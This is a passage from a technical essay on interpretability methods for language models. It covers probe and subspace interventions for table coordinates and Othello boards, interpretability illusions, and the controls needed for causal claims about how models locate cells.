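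Ransome then trained a subspace for the swap itself. For names i and j, with activations as row vectors and three learned directions as the rows of W,

r_i* = r_i − r_iWᵀW + r_jWᵀW,

and the same with i and j exchanged. Training on 192 prompts raised the probability of the other person's drink, with the model frozen. On 64 new prompts, swapping the learned subspace changed the answer to that drink 86% of the time. Only later did Ransome recognize the method as a variant of DAS.

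The comparison is not entirely even. The formula is an exact subspace swap only if the rows of W are perpendicular and have length one, and the essay mentions no constraint that ensures this. A single row of length √2, for example, would move the activation twice as far as the real difference between the names, so part of the learned subspace's advantage could come from making a larger change to the activation. The 98% accuracy is also for the full probes, while the swap used only their top three components.

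In a second experiment, the probe directions had more effect. At the final colon of the prompt, probes again had 98% accuracy. Ransome copied the three-dimensional part from a prompt that asked about the same person but put them in a different place in the order, so a change of name couldn't explain the result. With the probe components, the model gave the answer for the new index 60% of the time, mostly when that index was first or second. With a learned subspace, it did so 88% of the time, and the successes were spread more evenly across indices.

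In the learned subspace, the indices lie on a different curve for each number of people. When Ransome pooled all the prompts, the curves overlapped and no longer separated the indices, which may be why training a linear probe on all the prompts produced other directions. The essay calls this interpretation preliminary, because the subspace might combine an index with a separate representation of the number of people. The same problem could arise in tables if the column code changed with the table's width.

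### Othello boards that a probe can change

Intervening along probe directions changes the behaviour of transformers trained to play Othello. According to *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), Li and colleagues first changed a model's predicted moves by intervening on its activations. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that adding a linear probe's weight vector is enough to do this, provided that the probe labels pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

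This is a strict test of sufficiency, because an intervention that only disrupted the model would not make it produce the legal moves for the altered board.

Chawla and colleagues asked how exact the direction has to be. They trained small eight-layer transformers on pairs of games with different rules. One Othello variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost pieces of a captured line. Another, DelFlank, deletes captured pieces and has different rules for legal moves. In each mixed model, they fitted separate board probes for ordinary Othello and the variant. Corresponding probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers for NoMidFlip, but only about 0.67 for DelFlank.

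They then edited the board of one game with the probe for the other, adding five times that probe's weight vector for a square's new state. In both variants, the mismatched probes led to nearly as few errors in the predicted moves as the matching ones.

A cosine of 0.67 corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees, so the added vector's component in the intended direction is still about two thirds of its length. The researchers add the vector at all eight layers, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. They acknowledge that this may push harder than necessary. The result shows that the model responds to a broad range of directions around the probe's, but it doesn't show that either probe has found the exact direction the model uses.

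Another variant, Iago, shows that a model can use two representations of the same form in nearly perpendicular directions, so perpendicular probes need not indicate different representations. Iago keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. The raw similarity between the two sets of probes was about 0.03, no better than chance, but a rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors after the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation between the full activations of the two games. When they applied it at any one layer except the last while the model read a game in ordinary notation, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

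The study comes closest to testing both requirements with a different variable, which game is being played. Many sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers traced the choice between the games to an MLP in layer 4, followed by one attention head and the MLP in layer 5. To test sufficiency, they steered these components and looked at the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games. The share of it on moves legal in ordinary Othello was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Othello and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

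The researchers ablated the same components to test whether they were necessary. The total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. This increase is the specific error one would expect if the model no longer had information about which game was being played. However, most of the lost probability appears to have gone to moves illegal in both games, so the ablation also did some general damage.

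The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Adding a game-identity vector strongly affected the choice between Othello and NoMidFlip at layer 5, but had little effect at other layers. For DelFlank, a similar vector worked at layers 2 and 3 and had almost no effect at layer 5. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### Which cases table coordinates resemble

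One difference between the two groups is where the decoded information comes from. No token in an Othello game records the current colour of a square, because later moves can flip the piece, so the model has to compute the colours to predict legal moves. A date is written in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by reading traces of the words. The ordering index, like the colours, isn't written in the prompt, yet Ransome's probe on the name tokens still decoded a version of it that had no effect. A probe direction is more likely to matter when the model has to compute the quantity, but this isn't guaranteed.

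The other difference is that the Othello experiments add vectors repeatedly across layers, while the experiments on dates and names remove or swap a component at one layer. An inaccurate direction is less of a problem for addition than for removal. If a probe direction has a cosine of 0.67 with the direction the model uses, 67% of an added vector's length lies along the direction the model uses, and a larger multiple makes up the rest. Removing the probe direction leaves 55% of the signal, and no setting can correct that. None of the three studies both adds and removes the same probe direction, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the models and how much from the methods.

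On present evidence, table coordinates resemble the Othello case more closely. A column index isn't written in the text, so the model has to compute it. Dai and colleagues also found that vectors for column shifts move the output in the intended direction. Zhang and colleagues found the same, although most of their effects were weak.

This resemblance concerns only sufficiency, and only for vectors made from average differences. Zhang and colleagues did not intervene along their probe direction, so it could have as little effect on the model's output as the date probe. They also did not remove a column subspace and measure lookup accuracy, so whether such a subspace is necessary remains unknown. The prompts with exchanged columns could test both sufficiency and necessity on one subspace. Swapping the column coordinate between prompts should produce "Lima" if the subspace is sufficient, and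 replacing the coordinate with its average should produce wrong answers that still come from Bo's row if it is necessary.

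## Controls for a causal claim

Suppose a researcher swaps the column coordinate between two prompts and the model answers "Lima" instead of "63". The swap could have changed the answer through a part of the network that is inactive on every ordinary prompt, so this result alone doesn't show that the model normally reads columns from the swapped subspace.

### A patch that works on an unused subspace

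In a toy example, an activation has only two entries. The first holds the column index but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every prompt, though raising it would move the output towards a later column. A cell in column 1 has the activation (1, 0) and a cell in column 3 has (3, 0). Both activations produce the same output, so the model doesn't use the column index stored here.

Now patch from column 3 into column 1 along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

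```
projection of column 3 onto v:   3/√2
projection of column 1 onto v:   1/√2
vector to add:                   (3/√2 − 1/√2) v = (1, 1)
patched activation:              (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1)
```

The second entry has risen from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the model had read a later column. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v holds the column index.

The effect needs both entries, because the first differs between the two prompts and the second can influence the output. Patching along the first entry alone gives (3, 0) and patching along the second alone gives (1, 0), and neither changes the output. Copying the whole activation also gives (3, 0), so it doesn't change the output either. If patching part of an activation changes the output but patching the whole does not, that is therefore a warning sign, and it is easy to check for.

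*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first entry's direction disconnected, the second's dormant, and their combination illusory. A search for the strongest effect would also find the equal mixture, because patching along (cos θ, sin θ) changes the second entry by 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its subspace for its effect on the output, so it can find such a mixture.

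The hidden layer of an MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden layer has 3,072 entries and writes to a residual stream of 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences such as "When Ana and Bo went to the shop, Bo gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Ana". They found a direction with DAS in one MLP layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although this layer contributes almost nothing to the task according to an earlier analysis of the circuit.

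For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction that they consider faithful. They supported it with experiments on the mechanism as well as its effect on the output. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. They also found the illusion in factual recall, where patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the model's weights. An edit could therefore change a fact through a layer that doesn't store it, which would explain an earlier finding that such edits work whether or not the fact is in the edited weights.

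This failure is not a major risk for the table studies. Zhang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues steer the residual stream with vectors made from average differences. In the example, the average difference between columns 3 and 1 is (2, 0). The dormant entry doesn't vary with the column, so the difference has no component along it, and adding the difference would have no effect. The risk is greater when a researcher trains a subspace to change the answer, because the trained subspace can include the dormant entry.

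### Whether the pathway is really dormant

The two-entry example can also be described in different coordinates. Let a be the projection of the activation onto (1, 1)/√2 and b its projection onto (1, −1)/√2. Both rise with the column index, and the second entry equals (a − b)/√2, so their effects on the output always cancel. In this description, the model has two working column codes, and the patch changes only one of them.

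Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are equivalent, but they consider real cancelling codes unlikely. They argue that if such codes were real, almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature would have to contain a cancelling pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

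A table can illustrate the first objection. Suppose that one entry holds the requested column's index, another holds the number of columns to its right, and a later layer adds the two to get the table's width. In a five-column table, a question about column 1 gives (1, 4) and a question about column 3 gives (3, 2). Patching the first entry from column 3 into column 1 gives (3, 4), and the model behaves as if the table had seven columns. The first entry's direction is an equal mixture of (1, −1)/√2, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the sum, and (1, 1)/√2, which affects the sum but is the same for both prompts. The first entry therefore meets the definition of an illusion, even though it holds a real quantity that the model uses.

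A wider range of prompts distinguishes this case from the original example. The sum is 5 in every five-column table but 8 in every eight-column table, so ordinary prompts with different numbers of columns move the direction that looked dormant. In the original example, no prompt moves the dormant direction. Researchers who have trained a column subspace can therefore split it into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, then check whether any natural change to the table moves the first part.

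Researchers disagree about how common truly dormant pathways are in trained models, and whether better training and evaluation would avoid them. This matters most for DAS on MLP layers, where a subspace can change the output even though most of the difference between the two prompts lies in directions that have no effect downstream.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (2, 1) could never arise naturally, because the second entry of a natural activation is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect behaviour, from harmful ones, which activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

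Very large additions can cause such departures. If a researcher adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and three times as long, the total length grows by a factor of √10. The rescaling before the next layer then shrinks the original activation to 32% of its former size, so the addition partly ablates all other information. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long their amplified steering vectors are compared with the activations, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from this shrinkage.

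Changes of natural size can also produce unnatural combinations. Suppose two entries, h₁ and h₂, both hold the column index, so natural activations are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and a later unit computes max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1). The unit outputs 0 on every prompt. If a researcher copies only the first entry from column 3 into column 1, the activation becomes (3, 1), a pair that never occurs naturally even though each entry is within its normal range, and the unit's output rises to 1.

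In their Othello experiments, Lee and colleagues check that every altered board is legal, with no disconnected groups of pieces, and that it allows different moves from the original board. These checks don't ensure that the activation is normal, because it may still contain traces of the earlier moves, which led to a different board.

To address this problem, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps the activations after an intervention close to natural ones. For a table, a researcher could train the subspace so that setting the column to 2 produces activations close to those from prompts where the requested cell is in column 2. A simpler check, which needs no training, is to measure the distance from each patched activation to its nearest neighbour among the activations of ordinary prompts, and compare this with the usual distance between ordinary activations.

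An intervention has to break some of the usual links between variables to test one of them, so a researcher can't avoid every departure from natural activations. But the choice of prompts can reduce these departures. If the header "age" appears in column 2 in some tables and column 3 in others, the model produces natural activations for both combinations, and swapping the column coordinate doesn't have to create a new combination.

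### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a linear map from activations to variables. A nonlinear map could also find a curved code. A researcher would use the nonlinear map to convert the activation into a row, a column and a remainder, change the column, and convert the result back into an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions such maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also report perfect interchange accuracy on the two-name task with randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task.

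This can happen if the map acts as a lookup table. Suppose every prompt produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can assign the right row and column to each activation, even if the model never computed either. When the researcher changes the column from 3 to 2, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the model answer "Lima". The interchange then succeeds on every prompt, but only because the map supplies the row and column.

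The usual defence is to restrict the map to a low-rank linear subspace and test it on new prompts. Even such a map can fit the peculiarities of a few hundred training pairs, because a subspace of rank k in a residual stream with d entries has k(d − k) adjustable numbers, which is 16,368 for rank 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

When a coordinate has few values, a linear map can fit labels that have little to do with the geometry. Dai and colleagues replaced the relation indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27, and PLS predicted these only slightly less well. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the indices. If the averages for the four relations were equally spaced on a line and the relations were equally common, a linear readout could reach an R² of at most 0.84 on 1, 3, 9 and 27. But if the averages span three dimensions, a linear readout can assign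 them any four numbers, including out-of-order sequences such as 3, 1, 4 and 2. A sequence that breaks the order would therefore be a better test than another rising one.

One control adapts the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used to control for flexible probes. A researcher assigns each header word an arbitrary column number that it keeps in all tables, then trains a subspace of the same rank to move the answer according to those numbers. The researcher can also train the subspace on a copy of the model with random weights. If either control succeeds nearly as often as the real search, the map is too flexible for its success to be strong evidence for the causal claim.

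In Sutter and colleagues' dilemma, restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the model's code is linear. This assumption is less of a problem for row and column coordinates, because linearity is part of the hypothesis. A small linear subspace that passes the test supports the hypothesis, but if it fails, the model could still use a curved code.

### Compensation after an ablation

Removing a coordinate can also make it look less important than it is. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that later components that do little on ordinary prompts can take over when a researcher ablates an earlier one.

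Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 6 logits, and one attention head contributes 4 of them. When a researcher removes that head, a backup head that normally contributes nothing adds 3. The lead falls to 5, so the researcher would estimate the first head's contribution as 1 logit.

Rescaling can have a similar effect without any backup. Dividing the activation (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second entry's effect on the next layer therefore grows by 25%, which can offset part of the loss.

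Compensation makes one of Zhang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They identified heads that attend from the row or column name in the question to the matching header in the table. Zeroing the outputs of the top 20 column heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while zeroing 20 random heads lowered it by 13.8. They conclude that finding the column doesn't depend on strong attention between matching words. But they zeroed only 20 heads, so it is equally possible that other heads did the matching instead.

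Researchers can measure a component's own contribution by ablating it while holding later components at their values from the normal run. In the example with the backup head, the lead would then fall by 4. Researchers can also ablate suspected backups at the same time. Dai and colleagues ablated heads cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest effect when patched at the last token, and replaced their outputs with averages instead of zeros. Accuracy fell sharply, and more than when they ablated random heads, so any compensation was incomplete.

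Because a model can compensate for an ablation, one that doesn't hurt performance is weaker evidence than one that does. Swapping a coordinate is less affected by this problem because it supplies a wrong value instead of removing the value, so a backup that responds only to missing information would stay inactive.

### Fixing the choices before the test

A protocol for a column coordinate starts with three separate sets of tables. The researcher finds the subspace on one set, chooses the layer, tokens, rank and strength on another, and runs the final test on the third with these choices fixed. For an interchange intervention, the natural strength is 1, which replaces the coordinate exactly.

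When researchers try many strengths on each test board, as Lee and colleagues did, an irrelevant vector can succeed through repeated search. If such a vector had a 10% chance of success at each of their ten strengths, and the chances were independent, at least one strength would succeed on 65% of boards. With the 100 combinations for two squares, at least one would almost always succeed. Real chances are neither equal nor independent, so these figures only illustrate the risk. Choosing the strength on separate data and keeping it fixed across test boards would remove that risk.

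### Random controls of equal size

The next control repeats the intervention with random subspaces of the same rank, to check whether any disturbance of this kind would change the answer. Fadnavis and colleagues used at least 25 random subspaces for each comparison in their study of dates. If the tested subspace is no different from random ones, it has a 1 in 26 chance of producing a larger effect than all 25.

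Matching only the rank of the subspace makes the control too lenient, because removing a random low-rank subspace changes the activation very little. To match the size of the perturbation as well, the researcher measures the length of the vector that the real intervention adds to each activation, then adds a random vector of the same length instead.

Most random vectors point in directions with little natural variation, so a stricter control uses real differences between activations. For example, the researcher could subtract the activations of cells in the same row and column of two tables about different subjects, then scale the difference to the length of the column vector. If this vector changes the answer as often as the column vector does, the model is sensitive to large natural changes of any kind. For a trained subspace, the fairest comparison is a subspace trained the same way on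 shuffled column labels.

The results are easier to interpret as differences than as ratios. Fadnavis and colleagues report that removing their trained subspace did 1,050 times as much damage as removing random ones. This ratio is a loss of 42 percentage points divided by an average loss of 0.04. An average random loss of 0.08 points would have been practically the same result, but it would have halved the ratio to 525. In two larger models the random loss was zero, so the ratio was undefined.

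### Prompts that separate the column from its correlates

The prompts with exchanged columns separate the column index from the header's meaning, but they need cells of varied length to exclude token position as well. Suppose the base prompt is the running table with the question about Bo's age, and the source prompt asks the same question about this table:

```
name | age | home
Ana | 41 | Rome
Bo | 63 | Rio de Janeiro
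```

The base table and the source table each have twenty tokens, and the answer to both is "63". That answer is token 19 in the base table and token 15 in the source table. The base table has "Bo" at token 15. The researcher swaps the subspace at the last token, where Dai and colleagues propose that the two coordinates come together. The predicted answer after the swap depends on what the subspace contains.

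| Content of the swapped part | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Column index | Lima |
| Number of tokens since the start of the line | Lima |
| Meaning of the header | 63 |
| The source's answer | 63 |
| Token position of the cell | Bo |
| Distance from the cell to the end of the prompt | Bo |

The number of tokens since the start of the line and the column index still predict the same result, because "Bo" is one token in both tables. Other pairs should therefore use row names of different lengths, such as "Bo" and "Maria del Carmen".

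Dai and colleagues varied distance in another way, by including some stories that returned to an object only after giving one to three facts about each object. They could still decode both indices from these stories, but they report no interventions on the stories, so the result rules out a simple effect of distance only for decoding.

Each header should also appear in different columns across tables, so that no word is tied to one column. Zhang and colleagues draw most of their headers at random for each table, which achieves this for all columns except the first.

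As with probes, testing on unseen table sizes shows whether the subspace encodes a column's index or its position as a proportion of the table's width. To show that the code doesn't depend on a particular delimiter, the subspace found in pipe-delimited tables must also work unchanged on comma-separated and HTML tables.

Success on artificial tables may not carry over to real ones. Dai and colleagues fitted their projection on a collection of real documents annotated with relations and tested it on others. It predicted the indices better in documents that resembled those used for fitting. They didn't run interventions on this collection, but a causal result could also be limited to text like that used for fitting.

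A source question about a different person tests whether a column edit leaves the row unchanged. If the source question is about Ana's city and the base question is about Bo's age, a pure column swap should give Bo's city, "Lima". If the model answers with Ana's city, "New York City", the subspace has carried Ana's row along with the column. This test only makes sense at the last token. At the word "age", the activation can't encode which row the question is about, because the name comes later and the causal mask blocks it.

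### Counting answers instead of logits

The main measure should be how often the model outputs the value at the new coordinate, because a logit difference between two answers ignores all the others. Suppose an intervention has this effect on three logits:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 12 | 6 |
| Lima | 8 | 7 |
| 41 | 11 | 11 |

The model now outputs "41", which is in the original column but the wrong row. The logit for "Lima" has fallen, but its lead over "63" has risen from −4 to 1 because the logit for "63" has fallen further. That rise alone would look like a successful shift to column 2.

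An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how much a count of answers could add. To find the heads that carry the indices, they paired two stories with the same answer. In one story, Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, and the example in the question asks for his home. In the other, the cities are reversed and the example asks for his birthplace. The answer to both is "Berlin". If a head carries the requested relation, copying its output from the second story into the first should make the model answer "Austin". But Dai and colleagues measured only the change in the logit for "Berlin", which could also fall because the patch did general damage. (The relation's meaning changes together with its index in this pair, so even an answer of "Austin" would not separate the two.)

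When Zhang and colleagues disable attention heads, they sort the answers into seven categories: the correct cell, a cell in the wrong row, a cell in the wrong column, a cell with both wrong, a repeated row header, a repeated column header, and text that isn't in the table. The same categories would suit steering. Successful column shifts would produce cells in the right row and the intended column, while general damage would spread answers over the other categories.

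The same categories can test necessity. If the model relies on the column coordinate, replacing it with its average should mostly produce wrong-column errors.

Finally, the intervention should leave unrelated tasks unharmed, to rule out general damage to reading or answering. Suitable tasks include finding a person's row, copying a cell quoted in the question, simple sums, and predicting ordinary text. Fadnavis and colleagues ran such a check on 240 prompts unrelated to dates. Performance fell by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for questions about durations. An average can hide a large drop on one closely related task, so it is better to report each task separately.

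### Controls in three studies

The next table compares this protocol with the interventions in three studies, leaving aside controls that they applied only to probes.

| Control | Column steering: Zhang and colleagues | Cell-based binding: Dai and colleagues | Othello tensor probes: Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | Not reported | Yes for perturbation; not reported for steering | Not reported |
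| Random perturbation of equal size | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cells of varied length | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Permuted headers or relations | Yes, except in the first column | Partly: order shuffled for two of three entities | Does not apply |
| Unseen table sizes | Not reported | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Other formats | Not reported | Steering repeated on tables and template sentences | Does not apply |
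| Column changed, row unchanged | Not reported | Partly: indices shifted separately, but only two answers compared | Does not apply |
| Output itself changes as predicted | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, for the full set of legal moves |
| Unrelated tasks unharmed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fixed strength chosen on separate data | Fixed at 8; choice not reported | Searched between 0.4 and 1.6; separate data not reported | No, all strengths tried on each test board |

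## How much of table lookup depends on coordinates

Even a column subspace that passed all of these controls would matter little if models usually found cells in some other way. To answer "What is the age of Bo?" from the running table, a model can match "Bo" to a row and "age" to a header, but it still has to get from there to "63". It could do so in at least three ways:

1. By index: it reads column 3 at the header and row 2 at the name, and finds the cell with both numbers.
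2. By recorded header: each cell's activation records the header and row name it belongs to, and the model finds the cell that records "age" and "Bo".
3. By type: it finds Bo's row and picks the only value there that could be an age.

The second route can also depend on coordinates, but earlier, while the model reads the table. To store "age" rather than "home" at the token "63", the model must work out which header the value belongs to. If the value's type doesn't reveal its header, the model needs a column index or some other alignment by position to do this in row-major text. It might therefore use a column index while reading the table and ignore it when answering.

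The next table shows what each route predicts when someone asks for Bo's age.

| Change to the table | By index | By recorded header | By type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "home" renamed "age", question asks for the second "age" | 63 | Lima or 63 | 63 |
| Columns 2 and 3 exchanged, headers included | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Only the words "home" and "age" exchanged | Lima | Lima | 63 |
| Many more columns | Errors in neighbouring columns | Errors under similar headers | Errors among similar values |

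Duplicate headers distinguish the first two routes only if the question identifies the column by position. If the question only mentions "age", an index doesn't help the model choose between two matching headers. *TrustDABench* (2026) describes such a case, in which Qwen3.7-Max assumed without evidence that one of two columns headed "Your age" was the right one. But the model was working through code that had already given the columns different names, so the case provides little evidence about its activations.

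Shuffling whole columns doesn't distinguish the three routes, because all of them lead to the right answer after a shuffle. A drop in accuracy shows some sensitivity to the arrangement but doesn't identify the route. *FREB-TQA* (2024) found that shuffling columns hurt performance more than shuffling rows, and that language models were affected more than the other systems it tested. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) found that column order had only a small effect in most cases.

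### Asking for a cell by number

A model can answer a question such as "What is in row 2, column 3?" only by using the cell's coordinates. In *NeedleInATable*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models for cells of the same tables in two ways, by row and column number and by a question in words. Llama-3.1-8B found 6.2% of the cells by number and 65.7% by words. GPT-4o found 26.0% and 68.3%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, found 65.9% and 81.0%.

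Some of this gap comes from the benchmark. Many of its tables have merged cells or several levels of headers, so it isn't obvious which row is the third. GPT-4o also wrote the questions in words, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly in a check. But the gap remains on flat Markdown tables, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.4% and 67.3%.

If the model had an exact index at every cell and could use it freely, questions that refer to rows or columns by number should be easy. Their difficulty suggests that ordinary lookup doesn't need an index that the model can also address by number. The model may still have an internal index but no way to turn the words "column 3" into the value it uses internally. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

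### Three stages in Qwen3-4B

Zhang and colleagues used patching to divide lookup into three stages. Their clean and corrupted prompts contained the same table but questions about different columns or, in a second version, different rows. They split the prompt into 15 segments, such as the requested header, the target cell and the column name in the question, and patched the residual stream of one segment at one layer at a time.

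In layers 1 to 16 of Qwen3-4B, patching the row and column names in the question had the largest effect, while patching the matching headers in the table had little. The researchers call this stage semantic binding. In layers 17 to 23, which they call the coordinate localization stage, the effect moved to the target cell. From layer 24 on, patching had almost no effect at any position. The last token must be an exception, because the model computes its logits from that token's final vector. The researchers conclude that by layer 24 the answer was already being passed to the end of the prompt. Three attention heads at the last token attended strongly to the target cell in over 70% of samples.

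The patching is stronger evidence for this order of events than for the names of the stages. For the first stage, Zhang and colleagues also compared the activation of each name in the question with those of all the headers. In the early layers, the correct header was nearly always the most similar. But the question repeats the header word for word, and identical tokens enter the network with identical vectors, so the correct header would be the most similar even before the model had matched anything.

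For the second stage, an effect at the target cell shows that the cell's activation matters in those layers. This would be true regardless of whether the model found the cell by its index, its recorded header or its type. The argument that the model used an index depends on the rotary interaction score, which can produce its diagonal even if the activations contain no column information.

### Why patching the table does nothing in Llama

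Zhang and colleagues report the same three stages in four other models, at different depths.

| Model | Matching headers | Locating the cell | Moving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1–12 | 13–18 | 19–28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1–16 | 17–23 | 24 onwards |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1–26 | 27–46 | 47–64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1–11 | 12–14 | 15–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–12 | 13–15 | 16–32 |

In both Llama models, however, patching the table's tokens had almost no effect at any layer. The effect of patching moved directly from the names in the question to the last token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen models use the table's tokens to hold intermediate results, while Llama models retrieve the answer directly from the end of the prompt.

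The order of the question and the table in the prompt could explain the Llama result by itself. If the question follows the table, the clean and corrupted runs have identical vectors at every table token, so patching those vectors from one run to the other has exactly zero effect in every model. The list of 15 segments puts the question last, but the Qwen effect at the target cell would be impossible with that order. The printed sample prompt puts the question first, and with that order the contrast between the two families would be a real finding. The paper does not say whether the order varied between experiments.

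Even when the question comes first, a zero effect wouldn't count against a coordinate stored at the table's tokens, because "63" is in column 3 in both runs and the patch replaces a column index of 3 with the same index. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's later heads read the answer from the stored keys and values of the table's tokens. The model computes those keys and values from the residual streams at the same tokens, so a column index there could still guide the retrieval. Patching between two tables with swapped columns, while keeping the question the same, would test this.

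### Whether the stages recur in other studies

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* finds a similar sequence in the 16 models it studies. Attention spreads over the whole table in the early layers and narrows to a few cells in the middle layers. In the late layers, the table's contribution to the residual stream grows. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention is most concentrated around layers 10 to 14, close to the layers where, according to Zhang and colleagues, the model locates the cell.

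The study also blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter did little harm in the Llama family (only 6.5 points in TAMA, a version trained on tables) but severe harm in the Qwen family. This supports the difference in timing shown in the table above, where the last stage begins about halfway through the Llama models and between two thirds and three quarters of the way through the Qwen models.

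The cells that receive the most attention are only a moderate guide to the answer. On 200 lookup questions, the researchers took the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, the correct cell was still among those 20 in 47.2% of cases and missing in 52.8%. *From Table to Cell* (2026) reports a weaker link. It compared attention with human-checked labels of the relevant cells and found that the attention of models reading from left to right matched the labels poorly. Models with attention in both directions did better and were more stable when the rows changed order.

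All of this evidence concerns where and when models attend. A model that located cells by their recorded headers would show the same narrowing of attention as one that used coordinates, so finding the sequence in 16 models doesn't make it more likely that they use coordinates.

### Row heads and column heads

The strongest evidence that rows and columns work differently comes from removing attention heads. Zhang and colleagues scored each head of Qwen3-4B by its attention from a name in the question to the matching header, minus its average attention to the other headers of the same kind. They then set the outputs of the top 20 row heads and the top 20 column heads to zero.

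Removing the row heads lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2% (5.8% in the appendix). Removing the column heads lowered it by only 6.6 points, less than removing random heads did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model finds rows by matching words and columns by their position.

The column result has two weaknesses besides the possibility that other heads did the matching or compensated for the loss. A head with a high attention weight doesn't necessarily write much to the residual stream, so selecting heads by attention weight could have missed the ones that matter. The study of 16 models found this mismatch for the system prompt, which received a lot of attention in most layers but contributed little. A single random set of 20 heads is also a poor baseline, because it can include a head that every lookup needs. An average over many random sets from the same layers would be better.

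The selection also depends on whether the table or the question comes first in the prompt. A name in the question can attend to a header only if the table comes first, but patching the target cell can have an effect only if the question comes first. The heads and the second stage therefore can't come from the same kind of prompt, unless the question appeared on both sides of the table.

A simpler explanation for why columns survive the ablation is that the model may not need the header line. In the synthetic tables, each category has its own values. The director's row in the sample prompt contains "epic", "Dust", "Velvet" and "Topaz", and only one of these is a gemstone. Once the model has found the row, it can identify the column from the type of value. It can't identify the row this way, because every row contains one value of each type. Even a model with no column index would therefore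 need to match the row but could do without matching the column.

Types can't fully explain table lookup, because the extra pipes before the target column caused many errors, and a model that selected the gemstone by type alone should have ignored them. Repeating the head ablation on tables of random codes would show how much types contributed.

The row result also has a weakness. If the 20 heads only matched rows, removing them should produce values from the right column and the wrong row. Such errors made up 29.4% of the answers and less than a third of all the mistakes, although the appendix describes them as the vast majority. The other mistakes suggest that the ablation damaged more than the choice of row.

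When Zhang and colleagues removed the same row heads while the model answered questions about 2 to 11 rows at once, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 0.4%. They infer that the model reuses these heads and handles all the rows in parallel. Reuse is plausible, but a model that almost always fails on one row would probably fail on several too. The result doesn't establish parallel processing either, because the model writes its list one token at a time and could look up each value just before writing it. For questions about several columns, the evidence is again the rotary interaction score, which was high at all the requested columns.

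### Position and content in long lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, measured more directly how much position contributes, using lists. They made the possible routes to the answer conflict and counted which one determined it. In the original prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

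The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the source into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The vector could carry three kinds of information:

- Position: the question is about the second person. In the original, this gives "jam".
- The word in the question, "Ann". In the original, this gives "ale".
- A pointer to the item itself, "pie", which is Pete's in the original.

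If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

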